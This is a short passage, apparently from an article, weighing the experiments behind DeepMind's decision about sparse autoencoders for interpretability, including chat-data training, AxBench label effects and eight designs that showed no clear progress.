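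The experiments behind the decision are more informative than the decision itself, but they do not support any single explanation. Training on chat data improved results, and better labels had a large effect in AxBench, which suggests that some of the failures are avoidable. There was no clear progress across eight designs, which suggests that the usual improvements to SAEs do not address the other failures. DeepMind's team said it did not know whether "true concepts" exist in a model at all, and argued that safety work may not need them if an approximate description is good enough.
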